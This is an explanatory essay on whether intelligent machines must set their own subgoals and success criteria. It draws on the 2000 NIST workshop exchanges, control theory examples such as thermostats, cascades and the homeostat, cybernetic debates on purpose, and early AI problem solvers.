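# Whether intelligent systems must set their own subgoals and success criteria

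## The demand for self-set subgoals and success criteria

Definitions of machine intelligence usually call a system intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its goals. Such definitions leave open where the goals come from and who decides whether the system has reached them. For most machines, a designer chooses the goal, often chooses the steps towards it, and writes the test that the finished machine has to pass. Engineers, biologists and philosophers disagree about whether such a machine can be intelligent, or whether intelligence requires a system to set some of its own goals and standards.

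The disagreement appears in compact form in a reply to James Albus's definition of intelligence. Albus, a robotics engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defined it in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (1991) as "the ability of a system to act appropriately in an uncertain environment". An action is appropriate if it raises the probability of success, and success means reaching behavioral subgoals that serve the system's ultimate goal. Albus placed both the ultimate goal and the criteria of success outside the system. Designers, programmers and operators typically set them for a machine, while an animal's ultimate goal is to propagate its genes, and natural selection sets the criteria.

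Albus wanted one definition to cover everything from an insect to Einstein, and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer possible, so his minimum requirements are low. A system has to sense its surroundings, make decisions and control its actions. It does not have to learn, since he thought many creatures behave intelligently on instinct alone. Above that minimum, the degree of intelligence depends on computing power, the sophistication of the algorithms, and the information and values in the system's memory, but not on who put the values there.

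The machine Albus went on to describe still sets many goals itself. One part proposes plans, a world model predicts what each plan would lead to, and a value judgment module scores the predictions for cost, risk and benefit. The planning part picks the plan with the highest score, breaks it into subtasks and passes those to the level below. If the sensors pick up an object that matches nothing in the world model, the system may select a new goal of identifying it, and explore it by pointing the sensors at it or even handling it, without an operator asking. Albus's later *4D/RCS* describes an architecture for unmanned ground vehicles as a stack of such levels, in which the lower levels produce "goal-seeking" reactions and the upper ones "goal-defining" deliberation. So Albus seems to have put only the top-level goal and the final test of success outside the system, leaving room for it to set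 many goals in between.

### The NIST exchange of 2000

In August 2000 NIST held a three-day workshop in Gaithersburg, Maryland, on how to measure machine intelligence. According to NIST's *2000 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'00) Workshop*, the participants were to discuss how to measure performance, evaluate intelligence, and relate the two. The US military research agency DARPA, the engineering society IEEE and NASA sponsored the meeting with NIST. Its program chair, Alex Meystel, drafted a white paper for it and spent several months beforehand moderating an e-mail discussion among its advisory board, which included Albus. *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems* (Meystel and Messina, 2001) contains the white paper, part of the e-mail discussion and the workshop's papers.

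The e-mails appear there as *The Preliminary Discussions*. Meystel began by putting three accounts of intelligence to the board, each of which came from one of its members, and asking what the others thought of them:

- The success account is Albus's definition, which Meystel shortened to "success in achieving goal".
- On the self-sustaining account, an intelligent system takes in information about the world, updates its picture of it, checks that picture against its goal, works out a suitable behavior, carries it out, and starts again.
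- The inference account locates intelligence in the mechanisms that draw decisions and generate new rules from old ones. These may exist as mere potential, and the member who proposed the account did not want to tie them to successful functioning at all.

John Laird, a computer scientist on the board, thought the success account fitted well with Allen Newell's definition of intelligence, which he admired. Newell, an AI pioneer, defined a system's intelligence as its ability to use its available knowledge to select actions that achieve its goals. Laird considered goals indispensable because he thought action without purpose was meaningless. He did not discuss whose goals they had to be.

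Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who modeled the dynamics of animal brains, did raise it. In his letter of 31 March 2000 he ranked the three accounts. He put the inference account last because it could not distinguish intelligence from the performance of any good adaptive controller, one that retunes itself as conditions change. He put the self-sustaining account first because it included the cycle of action and perception seen in animals, though he noted that it left out how animals build up a lifelong store of what they learn by acting. The success account came second. He objected that it did not specify that a system "must be enabled to create its own subgoals" within the ultimate goal its builder prescribes, or that the system must judge whether its actions are appropriate and successful "by criteria of its own design". In living things, he wrote, both functions belong to intentionality,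 his word for the way animals direct their behavior at goals, and "an intelligent device must have this."

Freeman conceded that the builder could prescribe the ultimate goal, as Albus had allowed. Under Albus's definition, success means achieving the subgoals, no matter who set them, and the machine in the rest of his paper sets quite a few itself. Freeman and Albus directly contradict each other only on the criteria of success, which Albus placed outside the system and Freeman inside it.

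In *Performance of intelligent systems governed by internally generated goals*, Freeman describes intelligent behavior in broader terms, as the "flexible and creative pursuit of endogenously defined goals", that is, goals that arise within the system. Taken by itself, the phrase could cover ultimate goals as well as subgoals. Meystel copied the sentence into NIST's white paper *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, which adopts Albus's 1991 definition a few pages earlier.

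Meystel had met the same problem in his own draft, by a different route. He listed the features of an intelligent agent but left one blank, as "Feature X", because he could not yet answer two questions: who creates the goal at the most general level of the system, and can a system formulate a goal internally? In his account, an action that one level decides on becomes the goal of the more detailed level below it. Each level therefore gets its goal from outside itself, though most of these goals come from inside the machine. The problem arises at the top because there is no higher level to supply a goal. Cliff Joslyn, who discussed the point with Meystel in June, did not see this as a problem. He held that one can find an intelligence in a control system only if an external source provides a goal state. Meystel's white paper also allowed for such machines, giving the example of a hotel climate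 system that learns its guests' habits and draws up its own schedule for the heating and cooling units. NIST calls it "subserviently autonomous", meaning that it controls its own behavior while its users completely determine its goals.

Dimitar Filev, an engineer at Ford, treated the question as one of degree. In a note that Meystel circulated on 27 May 2000, he asked whether any clear border separates intelligent controllers from others. Many engineers called controllers intelligent by default if they used neural networks, fuzzy logic or genetic algorithms, and control theorists replied that their own mathematical methods were no less intelligent. Filev preferred to start from Albus's definition and consider the type of uncertainty in the environment, the controller's strategy for pursuing its goals, and its capability "to automatically create and update its subgoals".

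On this scale, a robust controller, which keeps working when the numbers in its model of the world are somewhat wrong, has a basic level of intelligence. A controller that analyzes its situation, chooses among alternative actions to suit it and then adapts has a higher level. Filev thought that very few control algorithms, if any, satisfied the definition in a broad sense. Engineers had so far used neural and fuzzy methods mostly to approximate functions, and he expected controllers with "dynamically created and updated subgoals" to arrive once they used these methods to make decisions. Filev considered adaptive controllers partly intelligent, whereas Freeman faulted an account of intelligence for including them.

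### Two demands in one sentence

Freeman's objection joins two requirements with "and", so they are easy to mistake for one. The *subgoal demand* is that an intelligent system must create its own subgoals within a goal that someone else prescribes. The *criterion demand* is that it must judge its success by criteria of its own design. The terms used in the board's e-mails are too loose to keep the two demands apart.

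A *goal* is an outcome towards which a system directs its activity. Albus defined it more narrowly, as an event that successfully terminates a task. That definition suits a robot welding a car body better than a hotel's climate system, because keeping rooms comfortable has no final event. A system's *ultimate goal* is the outcome that designers or evolution shaped it to bring about, and all its other goals are subordinate to it. A *subgoal* is an intermediate outcome that the system pursues because it serves a higher goal. Subgoals can have subgoals of their own, as in the levels that Albus and Meystel described.

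A *success criterion* is a test for whether, or how well, a system has met a goal. It is an *external criterion* if someone or something other than the system both sets and applies it. An *internal evaluator*, such as Albus's value judgment module, is the part of a system that scores the system's own states, plans or results while it works.

Suppose a firm tells a courier to deliver a parcel to a certain address by noon but doesn't say how. She decides to refuel first, to go around the town center because it is market day, and to phone the recipient from the corner so that somebody comes to the door. She set these subgoals herself. But the firm decided that a delivery counts only if the recipient signs its handset before noon. If the recipient signs at 12:05, the delivery has failed, even if the recipient is delighted. The courier therefore meets the demand for self-set subgoals but not the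 demand for self-set success criteria.

Her colleague works under the opposite arrangement. The firm gives him a sheet with every turn, stop and phone call on it, including what to do if nobody answers, and he follows it exactly. But the firm has not told him when to mark a job as well done, so over the months he has worked out his own standard. He marks a job as well done if the parcel arrived dry, nobody passing in the street could have taken it, and the recipient did not have to look for it. The firm files whatever he marks. He therefore sets his own success criteria but no subgoals. The case is a little odd, since people normally use their standards to choose what to do next and he has nothing to choose. But it is possible, so someone can meet the demand for self-set criteria without meeting the demand for self-set subgoals.

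The first courier checks the clock and the handset herself, and as she drives away she knows whether she has succeeded. She therefore has an internal evaluator, but it uses only the firm's criterion. That criterion is not fully external in the sense just given, because she applies it too, but she had no part in designing it. Much of what engineers call self-evaluation works this way. In the list of features in NIST's white paper, for instance, the agent contains a device for value judgment that ranks its experiences and rules, while outsiders can measure its success. Such a system does not yet satisfy Freeman, who asked that the system design the criteria themselves. He did not say how much of a criterion a system has to design before it counts as the system's own. Even the second courier started from a word, "deliver", that the firm had given him.

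### Three readings of "must"

Freeman wrote that an intelligent device "must" have these functions. "Must" can be read as at least three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

On the *definitional reading*, setting one's own subgoals and success criteria is part of what "intelligent" means. A machine without these abilities is not intelligent, however well it performs, so the dispute is about a concept. On the *necessity reading*, nobody can build a highly capable system without these abilities. This is an empirical claim, and a single highly capable machine whose designers had fixed every subgoal and criterion in advance would refute it. On the *convenience reading*, engineers could build such a system without these abilities, but the work would be harder. One could test this by comparing the work needed to build two machines that perform equally well, one with the abilities and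 one without.

Freeman seems to intend mainly the definitional reading. He was criticizing a definition for what it left out, and he used his requirements to sort devices into intelligent and unintelligent ones. He did the same in June, when he wrote that an intelligent system learns through practice and that this "rules out ordinary thermostats". The title of his later paper, *Dynamic Models for Intention (Goal-Directedness) Are Required by Truly Intelligent Robots* (Freeman, 2005), fits both readings, since "truly" suggests a claim about the concept and "required" suggests one about engineering. He clearly had engineering in mind as well. The title of his plenary lecture, listed in the schedule in NIST's *Measuring Performance and Intelligence of Intelligent Systems* (2000), presents the study of intentionality in animal brains as a basis for constructing devices capable of intelligent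 behavior. It is probably fairest to credit Freeman with the definitional reading and a good part of the necessity reading.

Albus's definition of intelligence places the success criteria outside the system, so it does not require an intelligent system to set its own. Albus did argue that capable systems need an internal evaluator. Without value judgments, he wrote, any biological creature would soon be eaten by other animals, and an artificial system would soon disable itself by its own inappropriate actions. It does not follow that these systems must design the criteria the evaluator applies. He thought most animal species had less need to create new subgoals, since a library of inborn plans had proved adequate for surviving and reproducing.

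Filev held a graded version of the definitional reading, in which creating and updating subgoals makes a controller more intelligent, but a controller that cannot do this still has some intelligence. He also made a necessity claim, that drastic changes in operating conditions require controllers with a much higher level of intelligence. He did not require controllers to set their own success criteria, and he discussed success "with respect to a given criterion".

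Two other board members discussed how much weight such requirements carry, without addressing Freeman's directly. B. Chandrasekaran, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, wrote on 16 June about whether a thermostat is intelligent. He distinguished intelligence as something an observer ascribes to behavior from intelligence as the possession of a mind. He compared the dispute to one over who is the "real" mother of a child when one woman supplied the egg, another carried the pregnancy and a third raised the child, where the answer depends on why one is asking. He accepted that someone might consider Albus's criteria for intelligent behavior too weak, but said that debate has no "clear correct answer" and that one can only choose the more interesting or productive characterization. If he is right, no fact settles whether Freeman's demands are correct as a definition of intelligence.

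Chandrasekaran wrote that engineers may only ever get significantly intelligent behavior from machines that have minds, but that a mind is not logically required for such behavior, or at least nobody had shown that it is. He was writing about minds and experience, but the same caution applies to subgoals. Even if every capable machine turned out to set its own subgoals, that would not make doing so part of the meaning of "intelligent".

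Thomas Whalen saw autonomy as a convenience for some tasks. In comments of 30 May 2000 on the white paper, he wrote that people may be able to build a successful machine without it, yet find it easier to reach the same level of success with an intelligent autonomous one. His example was the inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep balanced upright from below. He said this problem is quite challenging with differential equations but a beginner's exercise with fuzzy control, which works from approximate rules. Whalen called a system autonomous if circumstances are likely to arise in which nobody can predict what it will do. That is not the same as setting subgoals, so his remark supports the subgoal demand only for tasks where the designers leave making up subgoals to the system. He did think the ability to set subgoals was valuable, and when Meystel asked the board what a measure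 of machine intelligence should contain, Whalen's list included generating "(sub)goals in a useful but surprising way" for the benefit of the system's users.

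## How fixed goal-seeking controllers work

A *fixed goal-seeking controller* is a device that reduces the gap between a value it measures and a target it cannot change. Engineers call the target a *set point*. The thermostat is the most familiar example, and Albus wanted a definition of intelligence that included it, while Freeman wanted to exclude it. Engineers have also built more elaborate controllers from this simple case. Some retune themselves, some supply targets to other controllers, and at least one rewired itself. The more elaborate the machine, the harder it is to tell whether it has set itself a subgoal or only computed one.

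### A heater that settles at 17 degrees

Take a room with an electric heater. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, T. The controller subtracts T from the set point, r, and the result is the *error*. The heater then supplies heat in proportion to the error, the room warms a little, the thermometer gives a new reading, and the cycle begins again. This is *feedback*, because the effect of the action comes back as the next measurement. It is *negative* feedback because the action works against the error. (Many household thermostats are cruder and switch the heating fully on or fully off, but the loop is the same.)

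Choose units so that the room loses heat at the rate T − T_out, where T_out is the temperature outside. The heater supplies K(r − T), where K, the *gain*, is the amount of heat it gives for each degree of error. The temperature then changes at the rate

dT/dt = K(r − T) − (T − T_out)

With a set point of 20 degrees, 5 degrees outside and a gain of 4, the loop works out like this:

| Room temperature | Error | Heat supplied | Heat lost | Result |
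| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15 | 60 | 0 | warms fast |
| 12 | 8 | 32 | 7 | warms |
| 17 | 3 | 12 | 12 | stays put |
| 18 | 2 | 8 | 13 | cools |

The room stops changing when the heat supplied equals the heat lost. Setting K(r − T) equal to T − T_out and solving for T gives

T = (T_out + K r) / (1 + K) = (5 + 80) / 5 = 17

So the room never reaches 20. At 20 the error would be zero and the heater would supply nothing, but the room would be losing 15 units of heat. The heater needs a standing error of 3 degrees to keep supplying 12 units. A higher gain shrinks the error (a gain of 9 brings the room to 18.5), but no finite gain removes it, and if the thermometer lags behind the room, a very high gain makes the temperature swing up and down. Engineers usually remove the standing error by adding a term that accumulates the error over time, so the heat keeps rising until the room reaches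 20.

Even the plain version reduces the effect of a change in the weather. If the temperature outside drops from 5 to 0, a heater stuck at 12 units lets the room cool by the full 5 degrees, to 12. The feedback controller lets it cool by only 1 degree, to 16, although it has no outdoor thermometer or other information about the weather.

The goal in this system is r, a constant that changes only when someone turns the dial. The equation contains no success criterion. At 17 degrees, the heater has failed if the householder wants a temperature between 19 and 21, and succeeded if she is content with anything above 16, but it does exactly the same thing in both cases. The subtraction r − T is a very primitive internal evaluator, because it scores the state of the room, but an error of 3 degrees only determines how much heat comes out. The controller has no mechanism for classifying that error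 as a failure or for revising what counts as one.

### Retuning, cascades and rewiring

Suppose somebody leaves a window open, and the room loses heat twice as fast for each degree of difference. With a gain of 4, the room settles at 15 degrees instead of 17. An *adaptive controller* has a second process that adjusts the gain. If its designer specified that the room should behave as it did with the window shut, this process has to raise the gain to 8, which brings the temperature back to 17.

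In *Intelligent Control*, Wilson, Marchetti and colleagues (2019) describe two ways a controller can adapt. A direct scheme adapts the controller's own parameters, while an indirect scheme adapts something else the controller depends on, such as its model of the room. They write an ordinary feedback controller as u = g(e), where u is the action and e is the error, and an adaptive one as u = g(e, K), where K can vary with what the controller observes.

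The gain of 8, which nobody entered, describes how strongly the heater reacts to an error. It is not a subgoal, because it is not an outcome the system tries to bring about. An adaptive controller can work very well without intermediate goals, which helps explain why Freeman was unimpressed by an account of intelligence that a good adaptive controller would satisfy.

*Cascade control* comes closer. In a building heated with hot water, a cascade uses two loops. The outer loop measures the room temperature and calculates how hot the water should be. The inner loop measures the water temperature and opens or closes a valve to hold it at that level. The output of the outer loop is therefore the set point of the inner one. Suppose the room's set point is 20 degrees, and the outer loop sets the water target 10 degrees above room temperature for every degree of error. When the room is at 17, the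 water target is 47 degrees, and when the room drops to 16, the target rises to 56. If the boiler has a problem, the inner loop can correct the water temperature before the room has had time to cool.

Industrial systems arrange such loops in levels. *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy* (2020), by Panos Antsaklis, a control engineer at the University of Notre Dame, gives the example of a steel rolling mill. Local regulators hold the rollers at set speeds, and a higher level chooses those speeds based on the order sequence, economic decisions, maintenance schedules and machine availability.

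Keeping the water at 47 degrees is a subgoal, since the inner loop does this to control the room's temperature. It seems more accurate to say that the system computed this subgoal rather than set it, because the designer decided that the water would have a target and wrote the rule that calculates that target from the room temperature.

Every program follows rules at some level, including one that comes up with a plan nobody foresaw, so rule-following alone cannot separate computing a goal from setting one. The difference depends on how much the rule leaves open. The cascade's rule leaves open only the value of a single quantity, so the cascade cannot respond to a cold room by adopting the goal of getting the window shut. On this view, setting and computing differ by degree, and the steel mill's scheduling level, which weighs several considerations against each other, is somewhat closer to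 setting goals than the heating system is.

William Powers, who brought control theory into psychology, used cascades to explain how people and animals behave. He placed himself among researchers who had tried to deal with inner purposes, a group he put between B. F. Skinner and Abraham Maslow. Skinner attributed a mechanism's direction and spontaneity to forces acting on it, while Maslow said people had higher "metamotivations" once they had met their basic needs.

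In Powers's hierarchy, each loop controls a perception. A driver, for instance, keeps the car looking centered in its lane. When a gust pushes the car to the left, the difference between where it appears and where it should appear changes the target for the steering wheel, which changes the targets for the driver's arms, and so on down to the tension in single muscles. Loops for the route are above lane-keeping, and loops for the driver's principles are far above those. Each level supplies set points to the one below, as in the heating system. Unlike a thermostat's set point, which anyone can change with an external dial, the driver's set points are all inside the driver.

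In a hierarchy like this, no higher loop gives the top loop its set point, which is the same problem that left Meystel's "Feature X" blank. Powers dealt with it by adding a separate process called reorganization. This process monitors a few variables with inherited targets, such as those that keep the body fed and warm. When these variables stay off target, it makes random changes to the hierarchy until they recover. The result may be a new loop that controls something the organism never controlled before, and so a new *kind* of subgoal that neither evolution nor a teacher specified. The word "set" fits this subgoal better than it fits the 47-degree water, even though the changes that produced it were random.

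The English psychiatrist Ross Ashby had built a machine on a similar principle in the late 1940s. His *homeostat* consisted of four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled an electric current to the other units, which moved their magnets. Ashby chose a central range for every magnet. As long as all four stayed within it, the wiring stayed the same. When a magnet strayed out of its range, a relay moved a switch in that unit to the next of 25 positions. Each position changed the strength and direction of the incoming currents in a way that Ashby had picked at random. The switch kept stepping until the magnets settled down. Four switches with 25 positions each allow 390,625 combinations, and Ashby did not know beforehand which one the machine would end up with. If he reversed a connection, so that a current that had steadied a magnet now drove it away, the machine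 went through further combinations until it found one that worked.

Ashby called the quantities that must stay within bounds *essential variables*. *Goal-directedness*, an online reference article by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica, gives the example of human body temperature, which must stay between roughly 35 and 40 degrees.

The homeostat changes far more of itself than an adaptive heater does, but it is hard to find a subgoal in it. It switches from one wiring to another until the magnets are back in range, without aiming for any particular wiring as a step towards stability. It also does not set its own success criterion, because Ashby chose the ranges. A machine can therefore greatly change how it reaches its goal and still meet neither of Freeman's demands.

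### The Artificial Climate System

The hotel climate system in NIST's white paper is a harder case because its users do not know how to specify what they want. Meystel develops the example in stages. In the first, the system holds temperature and humidity within given limits. In the second, experimenters work out a function of temperature, humidity and time based on what people find comfortable, and the system keeps its value within bounds. Many combinations of temperature and humidity meet this goal, so the goal is no longer one particular state.

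In the third stage nobody knows the function, so the system has to learn it by observing the guests. It records how often they switch the ventilator, the cooling unit and the humidifier on or off, along with the temperature and humidity at those moments. From this it learns who asks for what, and when. Meystel suggested that it could also relate the guests' habits to the weather outside. The learning is meant to reduce human intervention, so the system is working better if people adjust it less often. When guests' habits conflict, a system that minimizes the total number of interventions has in effect found a consensus. The hotel's owner also wants to save money, so the system has to use as little energy as possible while keeping the average number of complaints below some level.

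Suppose the system ends up cooling a certain room to 21 degrees from seven every evening. No designer, owner or guest entered that target. The system arrived at it from evidence, keeps it because it serves the guests' comfort, and will drop it when a guest with other habits moves in. This seems to be about as much subgoal-setting as Freeman's first demand requires within a narrow domain. One could still object that the designer decided in advance that subgoals would be temperatures, humidities and times, and that the system only fills in the values.

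The demand that a system set its own success criteria is easier to judge. The system learns what each guest finds comfortable, so it acquires an internal evaluator that its designers did not write line by line. But they chose the measure it learns from, which is the number of interventions. A guest who gives up on the controls and opens a window, or who cannot find the controls, produces the same perfect score as a guest who is comfortable. The system cannot detect that the measure is wrong in these cases, and more learning of the same kind would only make it better at keeping the number of interventions down.

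NIST's term for such machines, "subserviently autonomous", fits this well. In the white paper, a system would move beyond subservience by being "equipped with a self", not by learning better. It would still try to satisfy the guests and the owner, but its main concern would be its own life span, so it would work to slow its aging and become more reliable. Heylighen and Joslyn draw a similar distinction between living systems, whose primary goal of survival was built in by natural selection, and thermostats and autopilots, whose primary goals are constructed by designers. But neither the organism nor the thermostat chose its goal, so it is not obvious why the organism's goal should be more its own.

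Meystel considered an intelligent system excessive for jobs that a designer can specify completely. He pointed out that an "obtuse" device can hold a room at a given temperature very well, while an intelligent one may start to interfere with the humidity, look for patterns in the operator's recent commands and do other things that the user does not need. Self-set subgoals make an engineer's work easier mainly where nobody can list the relevant variables beforehand.

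### What control engineers asked for

Some years before the NIST workshop, control engineers tried to settle what "intelligent" meant. In May 1993 the IEEE Control Systems Society set up a task force to define *intelligent control*. Antsaklis chaired it, and Albus and Meystel were members. The task force produced *Defining Intelligent Control* (1993).

The task force started from Albus's definition, almost word for word, and accepted that by this definition even a thermostat has a low level of intelligence. But it also wrote that an intelligent system must define goals as well as use them, and it listed autonomy in "setting and achieving goals" among the important characteristics of intelligent control. Albus, in his own contribution, repeated that goals and success criteria come from outside. The working definition at the end requires a system to adapt to unanticipated changes, handle them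 with a high degree of autonomy, and cope with complexity, but it no longer requires the system to set goals. Antsaklis compiled the text from months of e-mail and said only that no member objected to its main points. The report therefore shows that goal-setting was a respectable requirement among control engineers in 1993, but it doesn't show that they agreed on it.

Michael Lemmon considered a controller that treats a certain range of temperatures as "TOO HOT" and cools the system down. He argued that the designer is the intelligent one, because the designer decided what those words mean. He also worried that if the controlled system changed, the old meaning might no longer fit and the controller would keep issuing nonsensical commands. Lemmon wanted controllers to work out such meanings for themselves and revise them. Since "too hot" is a standard for judging the state of a room, this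 is close to Freeman's demand about criteria seven years earlier. But Lemmon wanted the controller to revise its standards in light of a well-defined control objective, and he did not ask it to choose that objective.

Meystel proposed a scale with four levels. A system on the lowest level only compensates for errors, as the heater does. On the second it also plans, but only in terms its designer supplied. On the third it creates alternatives that the designer never introduced, and on the fourth it reformulates its own assignment when the situation changes. The demand that a system set its own subgoals seems to require roughly the third level, depending on how new a subgoal has to be. The fourth level goes further than Freeman, who let the builder prescribe the ultimate goal.

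In 2019, Wilson and colleagues classified controllers by how much their designers leave undecided. At level 0 for goals, the designer fixes them entirely. At level 1, the designer supplies a function to maximize or minimize, and the controller works out how. At level 2, the specific goals change during operation while an overall goal stays the same, which is nearly the same as Freeman's subgoal demand. Level 3 covers abstract instructions such as "explore this region and collect data", and at level 4 the controller starts with no indication of what is desirable. Of the published controllers they classified, 28 were at level 0, ten were at level 1, only a few were at level 2, and none were higher. Many of the level 0 controllers set no goals of their own but still counted as intelligent in their scheme, because they used AI techniques and adapted while running.

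In 1993, Antsaklis wanted controllers with more autonomy in achieving "and even setting" control goals. He was more tentative in *Setting the Stage* (1998), where he wrote that a high degree of autonomy would "perhaps" imply that a system could adjust its own goals. His example was a future cruise control that picks its own speed to suit the conditions and the destination, decides whether to follow another car, and slows down when its camera detects a pedestrian about to cross.

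By the time of *Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels* (2019) the requirement had gone. A system is now autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can achieve all those goals under all those uncertainties without outside intervention. Its level of autonomy is

L = M_G × M_U

where M_G measures the goals it achieves, taking account of their number, complexity and importance, and M_U measures the uncertainty it can handle. An adaptive controller scores higher than a fixed one with the same goal because it copes with larger changes. Who chose the goals makes no difference to the score. Antsaklis notes that "autonomous" comes from the Greek for giving oneself one's own law, but his formula would give the same result if somebody else had laid it down.

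Antsaklis also defines autonomy as M_G divided by M_I, where M_I measures how much intervention a system needs. With a simple thermostat, residents have to change the set point when they go out or go to bed. A smart thermostat with occupancy sensors and a model of comfort changes it for them, so it has more autonomy for the same overall goal of comfort with little energy. Setting subgoals, in this case the set points, is therefore a means to autonomy in his theory. A system that met the same goal with as little intervention but without subgoals would be just as autonomous.

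The formula's scores depend heavily on how its inputs are scaled. Antsaklis applies it to the car industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. He gives every level the same value of 10 for its goals and stipulates the values for uncertainty, which gives a level 3 car a score of 60 out of 100. When he assigns values for intervention on a different but equally natural scale, the same car scores 2.5. The levels stay in the same order, but one could not use such scores to compare a car with, say, a hotel's climate system.

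### Whether feedback amounts to purpose

All these engineers wrote freely about the goals of controllers, but people were already disputing in the 1940s whether a feedback device really has a goal. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project did not succeed, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior in terms of negative feedback.

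*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, proposed studying behavior from the outside, through an object's inputs and outputs, and applying the same categories to machines and organisms. It called behavior purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement has no such final condition even though it serves its owner's purpose. The paper reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback, where the remaining error steers what the object does next.

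This account appealed partly because it made purpose scientifically respectable. Teleology had a bad name because it seemed to make a future state the cause of a present one. In a feedback loop, the present error causes the correction, so the goal does not have to act backwards in time. The paper also described patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. They may show no visible disorder when sitting still, but when they carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target in the same way, and Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement. The parallel is good evidence that feedback is part of how people carry out their purposes, but it does not show that having a purpose consists only of feedback.

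In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definitions in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* were too broad. The earlier paper defined behavior as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so a static object "behaves" if other things move around it. It did not specify what kind of relation to another object makes a condition a goal, and on an ordinary understanding almost any relation would do. A clock that stops at ten past four enters a definite relation to whatever else happens then, though nobody would call that its goal. Taylor thought one could not identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. His own account tied purpose to desires and beliefs, using "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he had never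 thought about it.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor's criticism in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked readers to imagine a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked whether the analysis of the car's behavior would differ in any important way if a mechanism were steering it instead of a human driver.

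They have a good answer for the stopped clock, at least, which is to disturb the system and see what happens. A delayed clock does not make up the lost time, but a torpedo that a current has pushed off course turns back towards the ship. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, so the test needs to be stricter. Heylighen and Joslyn point out that the marble returns without any effort, while a goal-directed system has to intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise last. The heated room passes this stricter test because it would cool to 5 degrees without the heater.

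Taylor's appeal to desire and belief is harder to dismiss. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal at some point. Yet a person can search a drawer for matches when there are none in the house, and then nothing exists to send a signal. A thermostat presents a milder form of the same difficulty, because the room at 20 degrees does not exist yet, only a setting on a dial. One can repair the theory by saying that the system compares the world with a stored target. But that means looking inside the object, which the 1943 paper had set out to avoid, and it requires explaining how the target got there. In the torpedo and the thermostat, a person put it there. The philosopher Hans Jonas later emphasized this point, arguing that such a machine carries out a purpose without having one.

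On the question about intelligence, the 1943 theory supports Albus more than Freeman. It shows that a machine can be directed at a goal in an objective sense. Because it classifies behavior by its direction and not by where the goal came from, it gives no reason to require that a machine have its own goals.

The management theorist Russell Ackoff made the origin of goals central to his classification of systems. In *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (1971), and in *On Purposeful Systems* (1972), written with the psychologist Fred Emery, he distinguished systems that pursue goals from systems that select them. According to *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, Ackoff and Emery attributed the lack of recent debate on the subject to "scholarly collusion in agreeing not to raise embarrassing questions".

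In Ackoff's scheme, a *state-maintaining* system reacts to each event in one fixed way, as a thermostat does. A *goal-seeking* system can try different responses, but only to produce the same outcome. The homeostat fits this description fairly well. A *purposive* system has several goals with something in common, and it can choose how to reach them but not which to pursue. The hotel's climate system is probably purposive. A *purposeful* system can change its goals even when its circumstances stay the same.

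How this relates to Freeman's first demand depends on which goals are meant, and later summaries of Ackoff differ on that. Berrisford's table in *Ackoff's ideas* describes purposive systems as defining their own activities under fixed aims and purposeful ones as defining their own aim, which is more than Freeman asked for. The entry *Purposeful (glossary)* (2025) in SEBoK, the systems engineers' online handbook, calls a system purposeful if it is free to determine the goals it needs to achieve an outcome, which is very close to the subgoal demand. It counts humans and "sufficiently complex machines" as purposeful, without specifying how complex a machine must be. Its companion entry, *Purposive (glossary)* (2025), classes most machines and software as purposive, along with humans performing set tasks on demand.

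## How systems form subgoals and whether they need to

The designer of a cascade decides what kind of subgoal the machine will have, and the machine sets only its value. Since the late 1950s, AI researchers have written problem-solving programs that also work out which intermediate outcomes to pursue and in what order. More recently, they have trained networks that seem to do the same, although nobody wrote a procedure for it.

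### Differences and impasses

The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began developing in 1957, relied on *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an *operator*, an action it can perform, that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't use the operator yet, it makes the missing precondition a subgoal and applies the same method to that.

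Suppose a robot in an office has to fetch a box from the storeroom, and the storeroom door is shut. The analysis goes like this:

1. The box is in the wrong room. Carrying would change that, but the robot has to be next to the box first, so being next to the box becomes a subgoal.
2. The robot is in the wrong room. Driving through the doorway would change that, but the door has to be open, so an open door becomes a subgoal.
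3. The door is shut. Pushing opens it, and the robot can push it right away.

The robot then works back up the list. It opens the door, drives through, picks up the box and carries it to the office. Nobody told it to open the door. If the storeroom were upstairs and the program had an operator for elevators, it would have set calling the elevator as a subgoal instead.

The General Problem Solver still depends heavily on its designer, who supplied its operators and a table linking each kind of difference to the operators that reduce it. Every subgoal it can adopt is a precondition that a person wrote down beforehand. But the program determines which of these subgoals to adopt, how many, and in what order, so the word "set" fits them much better than it fits the heating system's 47-degree water. Read literally, Freeman's first demand is already met by a program from the 1950s. Either the demand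 is easy to meet, or Freeman meant more by "create" than selecting from conditions supplied in advance.

Soar, a general problem-solving architecture from the early 1980s, creates subgoals for a different reason. When the knowledge immediately available doesn't settle a decision, Soar can set up a subgoal to make that decision. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *Soar*, describe this principle as covering every decision the system makes, and trace the architecture's descent from the General Problem Solver.

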